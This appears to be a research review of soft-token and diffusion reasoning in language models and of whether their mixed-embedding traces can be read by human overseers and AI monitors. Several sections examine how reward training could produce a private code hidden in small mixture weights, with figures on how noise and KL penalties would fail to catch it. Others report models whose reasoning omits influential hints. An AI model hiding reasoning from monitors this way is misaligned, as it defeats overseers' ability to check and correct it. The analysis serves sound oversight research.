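*A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts* (Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2026) removes the model's vocabulary output layer, or "head", during reasoning. A smaller matrix replaces it and scores 12,288 entries for a 1.5-billion-parameter model or 24,576 for a 3-billion-parameter one. Softmax and Gumbel noise turn the scores into weights for averaging a second set of learned vectors, one for each entry. The model uses the full output layer only when it writes its answer.

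Koriagin and colleagues initialize each entry by copying the output weights and embedding of a token that is common in mathematical reasoning, so the first mixtures are ordinary soft tokens with a reduced vocabulary. Training then changes both sets of copies freely. An entry that began as "therefore" keeps its place in the list, but nothing requires its vector to keep that meaning. After training, the weight of each entry in a mixture is still known exactly, but the entry's original word may no longer describe it accurately.

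One of their ablations suggests that the labels had not drifted far. They restored the original word embeddings and kept the other trained parameters. On AIME 2024, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score with one attempt fell only from 28.7% to 28.3%, though its score with 32 attempts fell from 80.0% to 76.7%. Switching to mixtures over the full vocabulary gave 29.5% and 80.0%. The trained model could still reason about as well with real word embeddings as with the altered ones, but a longer training run might have changed the embeddings more.

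An overseer could still apply the full output layer to each final hidden state to get a list of words. But the words' probabilities would no longer be the weights of the next input, so the readout would be as uncertain as one from the logit lens. This would also cancel the speedup that motivates the method, which is only about 5% for text generation in the cleanest measurement.

The 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 57.3% accuracy over the five maths tests with one attempt, compared with 61.4% for SofT-GRPO and 58.1% for the untrained model using ordinary tokens. With 32 attempts, it averaged 86.2%, one percentage point above SofT-GRPO. An overseer would lose an exact readout for an accuracy gain that appears only over many attempts.

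### Mixtures in training only

Fahes, Schmid and Arnab (2026), in *Soft Teacher Forcing*, use mixtures to learn from worked solutions, with no reward involved. The model first reads a correct solution and predicts each token from the ones before it. The program turns these predictions into soft tokens and blends each with the true token at the same position, using a random share α:

input = α × (mixed embedding) + (1 − α) × (true embedding)

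With Lyon as the true token, the toy distribution as the prediction and an α of 0.4, the input is about 70% Lyon, 27% Paris and 4% Rome. The model learns to predict the solution's next token from these blended inputs, but after training it writes ordinary text.

With this method, Gemma 2 2B's score on GSM8K rose from 44.7% to 49.3%. Fahes and colleagues also report gains across seven models, and like Butt and colleagues, they found that ordinary decoding usually worked best after training. The target at every position is a token from the written solution, so training constantly pushes the model to keep using words in the usual way, which rewards for final answers do not do.

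### Could reward create a private code?

A code could form without anyone intending it. Suppose a model often reaches steps where "so" and "thus" would work equally well. In some attempts, noise puts 10% of the weight on "thus", and the next step happens to respond in a way that helps the model keep track of a minus sign. Those attempts succeed more often, so training makes both the 10% weight and the response to it more likely. Because the same network produces and processes the mixture, each can reinforce the other. Eventually a small weight on "thus" could mean "the number is negative", while the top-token transcript still shows "so".

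The model has other ways to pass along a single minus sign, but Korbak and colleagues argue that a long chain of dependent steps has to go back through the input, and mixtures provide a way to do that. Unlike a code in ordinary words, a code in a mixture's small weights might not change the transcript.

Noise makes some codes harder to learn. Raising the weight on the second of two tokens from 5% to 6% changes the logarithm of their odds by 0.19, but the Gumbel noise in SofT-GRPO randomly changes the same quantity with a standard deviation of 1.8. A model would have to repeat the signal about 90 times before it stood out from the noise. The noise would interfere much less with a rough code based on which tokens are likely at all.

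Gaussian noise on the vector offers less protection. If two embeddings have equal lengths and are at right angles, shifting one percentage point of weight between them moves the mixture by 1.4% of an embedding's length. The noise totals 33% of that length, but it is spread over 3,072 directions in the smaller Llama, which leaves only about 0.6% in any one of them. A later layer that had learned the direction of the shift could detect it.

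Many developers already use another possible safeguard, a penalty for moving away from the original model's predictions, usually measured by KL divergence. The penalty's strength varies widely. Jain and Rappazzo set it to 0.2, Zheng and colleagues to 0.001, and Tang and colleagues to zero. Even a strong penalty might not stop a model from encoding information in small mixture weights, because going from a 95/5 split to 94/6 adds only about 0.001 nats of divergence. At SofT-GRPO's setting of 0.001, the penalty for that change would be a millionth of the reward for a correct answer.

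Developers could also reward readable reasoning directly, but a text grader can't grade a mixture. Jain and Rappazzo suggest drawing one token from each mixture and grading the resulting text. This would encourage sensible text, but it might also teach the model to produce mixtures that look sensible when sampled while the next step relies on something else. It may be safer to replace some mixtures with a single token during training, so that a model that depends on the exact weights would lose reward.

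The best evidence against a code comes from the ordinary-token tests of Butt and colleagues. Accuracy was usually highest when their models were fed back single tokens. It should have dropped if the models had learned to store essential information in the mixture weights, because single tokens discard those weights. Training with mixtures also had little effect on how the models handled ordinary text. On ARC, a set of science questions, the smaller Llama's average loss on the correct answers rose from 2.86 to 2.92 after training with mixtures on maths problems, compared with 3.19 after ordinary training.

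This evidence covers small models and short training. The runs lasted 4,000 steps with two problems per step, and no line of reasoning exceeded 512 tokens. Longer training on problems that need more serial steps would give a code more time to form and make it more useful.

None of the five papers on reward training tests readability in its main experiments, meaning whether a person or a monitor, given the mixtures, can predict what the model goes on to do. The papers give examples instead. Jain and Rappazzo show a puzzle about family relationships in which the trained model mixes "father" with "son". This mixture is easy to follow, but it comes from a single problem.

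Zheng and colleagues say that SofT-GRPO preserves interpretability, and support this with traces from two problems. In one, the two largest weights at step 288 belong to "No" and "Yeah". They did not find this combination in the untrained model's output on 1,319 GSM8K problems, and concluded that training had probably created it. But any particular pair of words is rare, so its absence from one set of outputs is weak evidence that training created it. The mixture might mean that the model was undecided about its last step, or it might have acquired some other use. To find out, someone would have to change the weights of "No" and "Yeah" and see what the model did next.

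A broader check would be to run the trained SofT-GRPO models with ordinary tokens, as Butt and colleagues did with their models. Zheng and colleagues do not report scores for this. The check would be especially useful for the Llama model, whose reasoning averaged 712 tokens per problem after SofT-GRPO training, compared with 5,254 after ordinary training, at almost the same accuracy. The other two models showed no such drop. The Llama model may have learned to be concise, or it may have put more information into each mixture than can be read from the words. If it lost accuracy when it could feed back only one token at a time, that would suggest it was relying on the mixtures.

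## Reading a trace made of mixtures

Nobody can read a mixed embedding directly, so a program has to turn each step into something a person can look at. It can print only the top token, list the top few tokens with their probabilities, or plot the entropy of each step.

Suppose a model working on a problem about the number 12 reaches two uncertain steps. At the first, "multiply" and "divide" each have a probability of 50%. At the second, "three" and "four" each have 50%.

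| Readout | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Top-token transcript | multiply | three |
| Table of top tokens | multiply 50%, divide 50% | three 50%, four 50% |
| Entropy plot | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The transcript leaves out half of each mixture, and because the candidates tie, an arbitrary rule in the program picks which half. The entropy plot shows the amount of uncertainty without the words involved. An even split between "(" and "{" has the same entropy as one between "multiply" and "divide", 1 bit, but is much less likely to change the answer. Averaging entropy over the whole run loses even more information because, as *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026) warns, the average masks local signals. One even split among 6,000 otherwise certain steps gives an average of less than 0.0002 bits.

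The table keeps the most, but it doesn't show how words from different steps belong together.

### The lost pairing

A reader can't tell from the table which operation goes with which number. At least three different situations would produce the same table.

| | Multiply by three | Multiply by four | Divide by three | Divide by four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two alternatives | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
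| Two other alternatives | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| All four combinations | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Result, starting from 12 | 36 | 48 | 4 | 3 |

Determining four percentages that add up to 100% takes three numbers, but the printout gives only two, the share of "multiply" and the share of "three". Ten steps with two candidates each allow 1,024 different texts, whose probabilities take 1,023 numbers to determine, but the printout would give only ten. Saving the weights more precisely doesn't help, because they would still be recorded separately for each step and wouldn't show which words occur together.

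As in the "New Angeles" example, the mixed embeddings also don't show which tokens belong together, but the model may still represent the pairing in its hidden states. While processing the second step, its layers can work out "three if multiplying, four if dividing", and later steps can attend to the hidden states that hold this result. An overseer with a perfect record of every input might therefore still not know whether the model was keeping two coherent plans, had dropped one, or had never formed either.

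The same problem affects diffusion language models, which fill in many positions at once and then revise them. In *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models*, Kawamura, Kawaguchi and Liu (2026) gave a model two blanks and a prompt that allowed either "Harry Potter" or "Star Wars". When the model predicted each blank separately, the most likely result was "Harry Wars". They point out that such errors occur even if the probabilities for each blank are exactly right. When they fed soft tokens back for another pass, "Harry Potter" became the most likely pair. A diffusion model's log can therefore show how a later pass settles the pairing. Soft Thinking never revises an earlier position, so its log can't show this kind of revision.

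Wu and colleagues describe a Soft Thinking printout in which the candidates at each step made sense only after the previous step's top token. For example, "let" was a lesser candidate at one step, and "I", which doesn't follow "let", was a candidate at the next. This suggests that a reader could, as a rule of thumb, read each step's candidates as continuations of the previous top token. But the pattern comes from one simple question, and the rule doesn't help when two candidates tie.

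An overseer could also run the model from "multiply" alone and then from "divide" alone, and compare the probabilities of "three" and "four". *Forking Fast* (2026) applies a more thorough version of this test to ordinary text. At each step, it takes every alternative token with a probability of at least 5%, samples many continuations from it and compares their final answers. The paper's reference data use 1,000 continuations per alternative, so a run with 300 such alternatives would need 300,000, and the paper looks for ways to use fewer. Even with that many samples, the results describe what the model does after one ordinary token, which may differ from what it did with the mixture.

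### Soft Thinking's example

Zhang and colleagues call Soft Thinking's output "highly interpretable and readable" and support this with one example, the multiplication 43 × 34. Ordinary reasoning took 157 tokens, while Soft Thinking's top-token transcript has 96. In clear English, the transcript splits the problem by place value, multiplies 43 by 4 to get 172 and by 30 to get 1,290, and adds the results to get 1,462.

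Zhang and colleagues also print the three most probable tokens at each step. Probability was more spread out where the wording could vary, as in the first three steps, and almost all on one token during calculations. At steps 36 and 37, the model split its probability between multiplying by 4 and multiplying by 30, with more on 4, and at step 42 it chose 4. They interpret this as the model exploring paths across consecutive soft tokens.

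The example is weak evidence of exploration. Solving the problem this way requires both products, and the transcript later multiplies by 30, so the model was only choosing which to do first. An ordinary run could show the same split in its probabilities. To find out whether the weight on 30 affected step 42, someone would have to remove that weight and rerun the model.

Zhang and colleagues did not test whether people or an AI monitor could use these traces to work out what the model was doing. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes between whether a person can follow the written reasoning and whether it contains all the reasoning the model needed, which is called coverage. The multiplication example shows that a person can follow the top tokens, but it doesn't show whether coverage is complete.

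### Three tests for a readout

A stronger claim of readability would need a readout to pass three tests.

1. **Replacement:** if the model continues from what the reader sees, instead of from the original state, its behaviour stays the same.
2. **Ordinary meaning:** the words affect the model in the way their usual meanings would suggest.
3. **Prediction:** a reader can use the readout to predict or explain what the model does.

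An entropy plot fails the replacement test because an entropy value, such as 1 bit, isn't enough to construct an input. A list of words without their percentages can also fail, as Zhang and colleagues' equal-weight mixtures did on AIME.

The top-token transcript does much better for models that have not trained on mixtures. Replacing one mixture with its top token changed little, and whole runs score about the same with mixtures as with ordinary tokens. In Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' own runs, QwQ-32B scored 97.1% on MATH500 with ordinary tokens and at most 96.8% with probability-weighted mixtures. On AIME 2024, the scores were 77.3% and at most 76.3%. However, the two kinds of run may reach the same answer by different reasoning. For a table of top tokens, the closest evidence comes from Engels and colleagues, who restricted what passes between DiffusionGemma's steps. A direct test would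 rebuild every input from the printed table, including its rounding and omissions, and compare the resulting text with the original.

A word in the trace may look relevant but play no part in producing the answer, so looking relevant isn't enough to justify reading it in its ordinary meaning. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) compares models that feed back hidden states with controls that don't. Patterns that earlier researchers had taken as signs of latent reasoning also appeared in the controls, and even in untrained models.

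The percentages also may not be the chances of each word, as a reader might expect. If "multiply 50%, divide 50%" meant an even chance of each, the model's next prediction should be the average of its predictions after each word. Kawamura and colleagues tested this on 70 short prompts with two to four blanks. In all four diffusion models, the predictions were closer to a weighted geometric mean than to the ordinary average. In one of them, LLaDA, the Jensen–Shannon divergence was 0.04 from the geometric mean and 0.21 from the ordinary average. Geometric averaging could also explain the green blend of "apples" and "bananas". Kawamura and colleagues included the embedding of a blank in their mixtures and fixed the length of the resulting vector, so the finding may not apply exactly to Soft Thinking.

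A single token can also be too short to identify a concept. In an example from *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026), a readout of a hidden state ranked "black" eighth, and the concept behind it was "black hole". A table listing "black" at 3% would look the same if the concept were "black box". The paper also reports that swapping one concept's internal representation for another's moves the model's answers towards those that fit the replacement. A similar experiment could test a soft token by replacing "divide" with "subtract" at the same weight and checking whether the result changes as the words suggest.

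### Can a monitor use the words?

The closest evidence on prediction comes from models that feed back hidden states. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) trained versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to exploit hints such as "I think the answer is 1020". They then trained monitors to detect when a hint had changed the answer. One version wrote out its reasoning, and another used CODI, a method that replaces written steps with hidden states. The researchers turned these hidden states into words with the logit lens.

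Each score below is the chance that a monitor ranks a case where the hint changed the answer above one where it didn't, so guessing would give 0.5. "New" means a dataset the monitor was not trained on.

| Monitor's information | Maths | New maths | Questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODI's ordinary output (the answer) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Words decoded from CODI's hidden states | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
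| Written reasoning and answer | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

The decoded words helped in maths, though most of the gain disappeared on the new dataset. They added nothing on the commonsense questions, where the readouts were mostly short, unreadable fragments. The type of task also mattered for written reasoning. In maths, the answer contradicted the last calculation in 79% of cases where the hint had changed the answer, and in 4% of other cases. On the commonsense questions, the model could easily write a plausible argument for whatever the hint suggested, so the monitor had less to find.

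These monitors learned from labelled examples, so they may have used patterns unrelated to what the words mean. A readout can therefore pass the prediction test and still mislead someone who reads it as English.

*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) is more encouraging in one respect. Where two latent-reasoning models needed their hidden steps, the researchers could decode the expected reasoning in up to 65% to 93% of correctly answered cases. They also developed a way to find and verify a written trace without knowing the expected one, which worked for most correct answers but only a minority of incorrect ones. This makes the method less useful for oversight, because an overseer most needs an explanation when something has gone wrong.

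Written reasoning doesn't always mention what influenced the model. In tests with misleading hints, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that in 11.8% of the cases where a hint influenced the model, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged the hint. A readout of mixtures could also miss some influences and still be as useful as written reasoning.

### Ordinary text is stored state too

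*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) argues that reasoning text can be essential to a model's work without explaining that work. It compares the model to a person who has to solve a problem on a whiteboard but loses all memory every ten seconds. In each interval, the person can read the board and add one word. The best word is the one that will help most in the next interval. It might be a bare result or a private abbreviation, so an outsider who read the board as an explanation could easily misunderstand it.

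Language models are in a similar position. Programs usually store the hidden states from earlier steps to save time, but the model could recompute them from the tokens. The tokens therefore contain all the information needed to continue the process.

Levy and colleagues illustrate the difference between state and explanation with the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each new number comes from multiplying pairs of earlier ones and adding the products:

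42 = 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1

Suppose a program stores the numbers 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and 42, and needs the first five to calculate the sixth. A reader who sees only the list can't be sure what calculation produced it. The program would work just as well if it stored 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 and 52 and subtracted ten whenever it read a number, but anyone who took those numbers at face value would be wrong.

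This argument shows what models could do, not how often they do it. Levy and colleagues cite studies in which reasoning text left out factors that had influenced the answer. Like Korbak and colleagues, they suggest that training on human text may incline models to use words in their usual senses, but they leave the question open. Text is also useful to an overseer partly because it is the stored state, so long chains of reasoning have to pass through it.

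With mixtures, running the model again from the top-token transcript would no longer reproduce its hidden states, because the transcript leaves out the weights, which are now part of the stored state. It is as if the person at the whiteboard wrote several words on top of one another in different shades of grey, and someone copied out only the darkest word each time.

Even with a perfect record of the mixtures, a reader would still have to interpret the weights. English speakers share an understanding of "therefore" and "however", but they have no convention for "therefore 90%, however 10%". The model can't learn one from human text either, because that text contains no mixtures, so any pressure from training to follow ordinary usage applies much less directly to the weights than to the words. For now this is mostly a concern about future training, because models that haven't trained on mixtures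 make little use of the lower-weighted words.

### Hesitation in the log

A table of probabilities can also show an overseer how likely the alternatives to each word were, which ordinary text does not. If a model writes "report the error", the words look the same whether "report" had a probability of 99% or beat "conceal" by 51% to 48%. An overseer would probably want to know about the second case.

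Some uncertain steps mark real decisions. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a model judging whether two financial values mean the same thing. The model was uncertain whether to write "transferred" or "financial", "2024" or "2023", and "different" or "consistent". The last choice determined the answer. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) likewise notes that models tend to be less confident at tokens that have a large effect on later text.

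But this is an argument for logging probabilities, which developers can do without mixtures by saving each distribution before the program chooses a token. Mixtures make the log necessary for a complete record, because "conceal 48%" is then part of the model's next input, whereas with ordinary text it records an option that was never fed back into the model.

Uncertainty is also only a rough guide to importance, since it often concerns only prepositions or punctuation, as Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found. Important decisions can also show little uncertainty, because a model may form a plan in its hidden states and then write every word of it with near certainty. An overseer could use entropy to choose which steps to check first, then sample continuations from the competing words to see whether the choice affects the outcome. This search would miss a plan written with near certainty throughout.

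## DiffusionGemma: a released model that passes mixtures between steps

In June 2026, Google DeepMind released the weights of DiffusionGemma, a model trained to take mixtures as input. That same month, Engels and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, tested how much of each mixture the model needs and examined which words the mixtures contain. DiffusionGemma doesn't write from left to right, so only some of their results apply to Soft Thinking and similar methods.

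### How text diffusion works

A text diffusion model revises a whole block of tokens over many rounds. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), each block starts as 256 random tokens from a vocabulary of 262,000. In every round, the model reads the entire block and predicts a probability distribution for each position, using the tokens to its right as well as those to its left. The program then draws a token from each distribution and decides which tokens to keep.

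To decide which tokens to accept, the program goes through the positions from most to least certain. It keeps accepting tokens until the entropies of those accepted add up to more than 0.1. If four positions have entropies of 0.01, 0.03, 0.08 and 0.5, it accepts the first three, whose total is 0.12, and rejects the fourth. Rejected positions get a new random token. The program decides again each round, so a position that held a sensible word may later get a random token.

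The rounds end when the average entropy is at most 0.005 and the top token at every position has stayed the same for two rounds, or after 48 rounds at the latest. A block typically takes about 12 rounds. The finished block then joins the context as ordinary text, and the model starts the next block.

This makes the model fast, at around 1,500 tokens per second on a single H100 chip, but less accurate. It scores 69.1% on AIME 2026, while Gemma 4 26B, the left-to-right model that Google DeepMind converted to make DiffusionGemma, scores 88.3%.

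### What passes from round to round

The next round receives the block's tokens and also a mixed embedding for each position:

S = softmax(ℓ / τ) W_E

Here ℓ contains the model's scores for every token at every position, W_E is the embedding matrix, and τ is a temperature that falls from 0.8 towards 0.4 over the rounds. Each row of S is a probability-weighted average of embeddings, as in Soft Thinking but without a filter. A small network with 7.8 million parameters transforms each row, and the model adds the result to the embedding of the token at that position.

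| | Soft Thinking | DiffusionGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Where the mixture goes | To the next position | To the same position, in the next round |
| Does a token go in with it? | No | Yes |
| Tokens in the mixture | At most 15 for QwQ-32B | All 262,000 |
| Did the model train on mixtures? | No | Yes |
| Can a later step revise the prediction? | No | Yes, until the block is finished |

Where DiffusionGemma is uncertain, it relies on its mixtures more than Soft Thinking does. The token at such a position is random, so only the mixture carries the model's prediction into the next round. A log of the tokens alone might contain "giraffe" at a position where the mixture was 60% Paris and 40% Lyon.

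Google DeepMind trained the model in two stages. In the first, it learned to restore real text after some of the tokens were replaced with random ones, so the target at each position was an actual word. In the second, it received rewards for good answers and learned to reach them in fewer rounds. The second stage raised its average score on two benchmarks by 10 points and cut the length of its responses nearly in half. The released model has thus had some reward training, although the two stages together used less than a tenth as many tokens as Gemma 4's own training.

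### Cutting each mixture to a short list

A mixture over 262,000 tokens is too long for anyone to read, so Engels and colleagues tested whether the model would perform as well with shorter ones. They cut the mixture at every position and in every round, keeping the eight most probable tokens in one version and only tokens with a probability above 3% in another. With either cut, the model did as well as with full mixtures on two sets of programming problems (Natural2Code and LiveCodeBench), problems based on the AMC, AIME and IMO maths competitions, and the science questions of GPQA.

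The program left the kept tokens' probabilities unchanged and spread the removed probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. For example, if a position has Paris at 60%, Lyon at 30%, Rome at 5%, Nice at 2% and thousands of other tokens sharing the last 3%, the 3% cut keeps Paris, Lyon and Rome. The remaining 5% is spread over about 262,000 other tokens, which get roughly 0.00002% each. This adds 5% of the vocabulary's average embedding to the mixture, and that vector is almost the same whichever tokens lost their probability. The input to the next round therefore still reflects the 5% total, but not the fact that Nice had 2%. A reader of the list can also work out the 5% by subtracting the listed probabilities from 100%.

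A printed list of the tokens above 3%, with exact percentages, is therefore enough to rebuild a mixture that works as well as the original. This nearly meets the replacement test from "Reading a trace made of mixtures", and by that standard it is much better evidence than anyone has for Soft Thinking's printouts. Engels and colleagues point out that the model never saw leftover weight spread so evenly in training, so the results may overstate the harm from losing the unlikely tokens.

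Equal average scores can hide individual problems on which the cut matters. Engels and colleagues list the search for such problems as an open question. Tighter cuts tended to lower scores, which suggests that the model does use some of the alternatives to the top token. Part of that drop could also come from spreading the removed probability over the whole vocabulary. Removing Lyon, for example, spreads another 30%.

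### What the surviving words were

A list can be complete and still make no sense to a reader. Engels and colleagues therefore ran the model on 800 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They let it write up to 1,024 tokens per prompt, always with the full 48 rounds, and compared the tokens that survived each cut with the text the model finally produced. A token counted as explained if it met one of these conditions:

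- It was the final token at its own position.
- It was a final token up to ten positions away.
- It was similar in meaning to the final token at its own position or a nearby one, which they defined as being among the 50 closest tokens in the embedding matrix of a larger Gemma model.

With the 3% cut, more than 85% of the surviving tokens met one of these conditions even in the first rounds. The mixtures were mostly guesses about what the model would write.

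The top-8 cut left many more tokens unexplained, especially in later rounds, when the model is nearly certain at most positions but the cut still keeps eight tokens. If "Paris" has 99.9%, the other seven share at most 0.1% and may be almost anything. Engels and colleagues think these extra tokens are probably noise but can't rule out that they carry hidden reasoning. It is somewhat reassuring that benchmark scores hold up under the 3% cut, which removes all seven.

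The matching rule is loose, accepting 50 similar tokens for each of the ten positions on either side, or about a thousand tokens in total. That is less than half a percent of the vocabulary, but models mostly predict common words, and a comma or "the" is likely to appear within ten positions of any point in English text. Comparing the same mixtures with an unrelated response would show how many of the matches are coincidences.

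Work on another diffusion model, LLaDA, gives similar evidence without using the generous rule. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Context Diffusion Language Models*, recorded the five most probable tokens at each position while LLaDA solved grade-school maths problems. The final token at a position was often among that position's top five from early on.

The remaining words never appear in the text or near it. In *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters*, a post about their study, Engels and colleagues put these at about 10% in the early rounds. They suggest that some may belong to other phrasings of the sentence, while others may be intermediate results that the model reasons with. An overseer would care much more about the intermediate results, but nobody has yet separated the two.

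### Monitoring compared with Gemma 4

Engels and colleagues also tested whether DiffusionGemma's responses are as informative to an AI monitor as Gemma 4's. The two models scored about the same on a published suite of twelve datasets. In some datasets, the question contains a hint or a user's opinion, and the monitor must judge whether this changed the answer. In others, every solution needs one of a few known theorems, and the monitor checks for signs that the model used one.

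Only six of the twelve datasets produced usable results, which complicates the comparison. In five others, including the test for deliberately wrong answers under threat of deletion, at least one of the models did not react enough to the change in the question. In the last, which tests whether a model lies about having seen a missing image, DiffusionGemma never misbehaved. The six usable datasets mostly measure influence from hints and the use of named theorems, and none involves a model trying to conceal something.

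DiffusionGemma also wrote shorter chains of thought than Gemma 4 in all these tests, and Engels and colleagues could not make the lengths equal. Earlier work with the suite found longer reasoning easier to monitor, so its shorter chains probably put DiffusionGemma at a disadvantage.

The length of the responses also helped it. Most ran over many blocks, and once a block is finished, the program discards the block's mixtures and processes only its tokens as context for the next one. So in a long response, the model's reasoning still has to pass through ordinary text every 256 tokens. A problem that the model can solve within one block would be a harder test, and future models may have larger blocks.

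The monitors read only the finished responses, so the similar scores show that DiffusionGemma's text is about as informative as Gemma 4's, but they don't show that its mixtures help a monitor. Engels and colleagues suggest also giving monitors the most likely words from each round, which might make DiffusionGemma easier to monitor than an ordinary model. However, each prompt to the monitor would be much longer and more expensive.

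### Two sentences at once

Even when every word on the list is familiar, it can be hard to follow how the model gets from one round to the next. Engels and colleagues asked how many square numbers there are between 400 and 800, and told the model to answer before giving its reasoning. In the third round, its predictions were a roughly equal blend of two sentences, one with a single-digit answer and one with a two-digit answer, most likely 12. The extra digit pushed every later word one position to the right. A simplified version looks like this:

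| Candidate sentence | Position 3 | Position 4 | Position 5 | Position 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There are 9 square numbers between… | 9 | square | numbers | between |
| There are 12 square numbers between… | 1 | 2 | square | numbers |

A printout would give only the columns, such as "square 50%, 2 50%" for position 4. It would lose the pairing, as in the previous section, but here a reader has a clue because the same words reappear one position later. One round later, the model had settled on 9. Over the next three rounds, it filled in its reasoning and corrected the answer to 8.

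Engels and colleagues find this somewhat worrying because it resembles a search that considers several candidate texts at once. But the two sentences differed only in a number and in their spacing. The researchers suspect the model can also hold two sentences with quite different meanings, but found no convincing example.

Readers can't tell from the finished text what order the model worked in, either. *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026) recorded when DiffusionGemma first accepted each token in 600 responses and measured how closely this order followed the order of the text, on a scale where 1 means strictly left to right and 0 means no relation. Maths, code, factual and open-ended prompts scored between 0.43 and 0.60, while structured data in JSON scored −0.04. Depending on the task, the model accepted an average of 6 to 26 tokens at a time. It also reopened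 accepted positions an average of 7.5 times per response, and only 220 of the 600 responses had no reversals.

Asaria and colleagues also checked whether low entropy at the moment of acceptance predicted a correct answer. On grade-school maths it did to some extent, ranking a correct response above an incorrect one 75% of the time. On factual questions it did so 47% of the time, no better than guessing.

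### The 3 that became "Gold"

In another test, Engels and colleagues asked the model to continue a sequence similar to the Fibonacci numbers, in which each term depends on earlier ones, and to write "Gold" in place of any 3 in the units position. With the ordinary Fibonacci numbers, the answer would begin 1, 2, Gold, 5, 8, 1Gold. This is difficult because calculating the 5 requires the 3, which must not appear in the answer.

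DiffusionGemma sometimes solved this by predicting the 3, working out the later terms, and replacing the 3 with "Gold" once those terms had settled. On other attempts, "Gold" remained the second or third most likely token. When the method worked, the 3 did not appear in the finished response, although Engels and colleagues consider it necessary for the terms that followed. They infer this from the order in which the predictions changed. Removing the 3 partway through and checking whether the later terms went wrong would be a stronger test.

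An overseer who read only the response would miss a step of the calculation. One who also read the predictions from each round would see a "3" where "Gold" later appeared, and could work out the missing step. The example counts against relying on the final text, and somewhat in favour of keeping the predictions from each round. It is an easy case, though, because the "3" had its ordinary meaning. Engels and colleagues conclude in their post that they now understand some of the model's methods, but that it is still harder to follow than a left-to-right model.

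### Does a mixture act like the average of its parts?

In September 2026, Kawamura and colleagues tested four diffusion models (LLaDA, LLaDA-1.5, LLaDA-2.0 mini and Dream) and found that a model's prediction from a mixture is closer to the geometric mean of its predictions from the mixture's parts than to their ordinary average. None of the models had been trained on mixtures, and the researchers did not change their weights.

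These models mark an undecided position with a special blank token instead of a random one. Kawamura and colleagues replaced each blank with a blend of the blank's embedding and a mixture of the top three candidates. For each of their 70 prompts, they then ran the model on every combination of blanks and candidates, up to 256 for a prompt with four blanks, and pooled the predictions in two ways:

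ordinary average: p(y) = Σ w_z p_z(y)

geometric mean: p(y) ∝ Π p_z(y)^(w_z)

Here p_z(y) is the probability of token y given combination z, and w_z is that combination's weight. The table shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's actual prediction from the blends and each candidate distribution. It is computed with natural logarithms, so its maximum is 0.69.

| Model | From the ordinary average | From the geometric mean |
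|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 0.210 | 0.041 |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 0.050 | 0.002 |
| LLaDA-2.0 mini | 0.220 | 0.084 |
| Dream | 0.057 | 0.012 |

With the geometric mean, any part of a mixture can almost rule out a word by giving it a very low probability. Suppose one word has a probability of 60% after one candidate and 0.01% after another, while a second word has 10% after both. With equal weights, the ordinary average favours the first word, by 30% to 10%. The geometric mean favours the second, by 10% to 0.8% before rescaling. A reader who treated the mixture's percentages as odds would use the ordinary average and wrongly expect the first word.

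Kawamura and colleagues conclude that preserving uncertainty can't fully explain why soft tokens help. They propose that the mixtures also push different positions towards words that fit together. To test this, they compared the models' predictions for whole phrases with those from filling the blanks one at a time, averaged over every possible order. For LLaDA, the KL divergence between the two was 2.20 with plain blanks and 0.25 with mixtures. The divergence also fell for the other three models. On short gaps in text that the models had written themselves, mixtures still gave the closest match, but by much smaller margins.

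The blank's embedding has 70% of the weight in these blends, so the test partly measures how a model combines a word with a blank and provides less evidence about how it combines two words. DiffusionGemma was not among the four models tested, and its training on mixtures may have taught it to combine embeddings differently.

The blends also raised accuracy. Filling in four tokens per round, Dream solved 32% of a set of programming problems with the blends and 18% with plain blanks. Plain Soft Thinking brings little or no such gain, probably because its mixtures replace a left-to-right model's top token, whereas a diffusion model's mixtures replace only a blank. Training can add to the benefit. After Hu and colleagues trained existing diffusion models on about 300 million tokens to use such mixtures, accuracy rose by 4 to 11 percentage points. These gains give developers of diffusion models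 a practical reason to keep passing mixtures forward.

### From rounds to left-to-right reasoning

Engels and colleagues' method would work on any soft-token model. A researcher could cut every mixture to the words above 3%, spread the rest evenly, and see whether accuracy falls. For the models in "Training models to reason with mixtures", this would directly test whether reward training had led them to store information in small weights. DiffusionGemma's result is encouraging on this point, because it is a fairly large model that was trained on mixtures and received some reward training, yet its accuracy on these benchmarks did not depend on the small weights.

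The comparison with the final text is harder to apply to Soft Thinking. Each of DiffusionGemma's mixtures is a prediction for a particular position, and the first stage of training scored those predictions against real words. When the block is finished, a researcher can look up which word ended up there. In Soft Thinking, no word ever replaces the mixture, so there is nothing to check it against. A researcher would instead have to change the mixture and observe what the model does next.

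A private code would also have less time to be useful in DiffusionGemma. Its mixtures usually last about 12 rounds before the block becomes ordinary text, whereas a left-to-right model can feed thousands of mixtures into one another before it writes a single token of its answer. (Counting each round as readable or not changes the length of DiffusionGemma's longest unreadable computation from 1.1 to 28.6 times Gemma 4's, as "Whether a mixture counts as a readable step" explains.)

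DiffusionGemma's weights still work without mixtures. When Google DeepMind ran them from left to right on ordinary tokens, the score on AIME 2026 rose from 69.1% to 84.2%. The model evidently does not need the mixtures to do mathematics, though it may still rely on them when it writes in blocks, where it gets far fewer passes per token.

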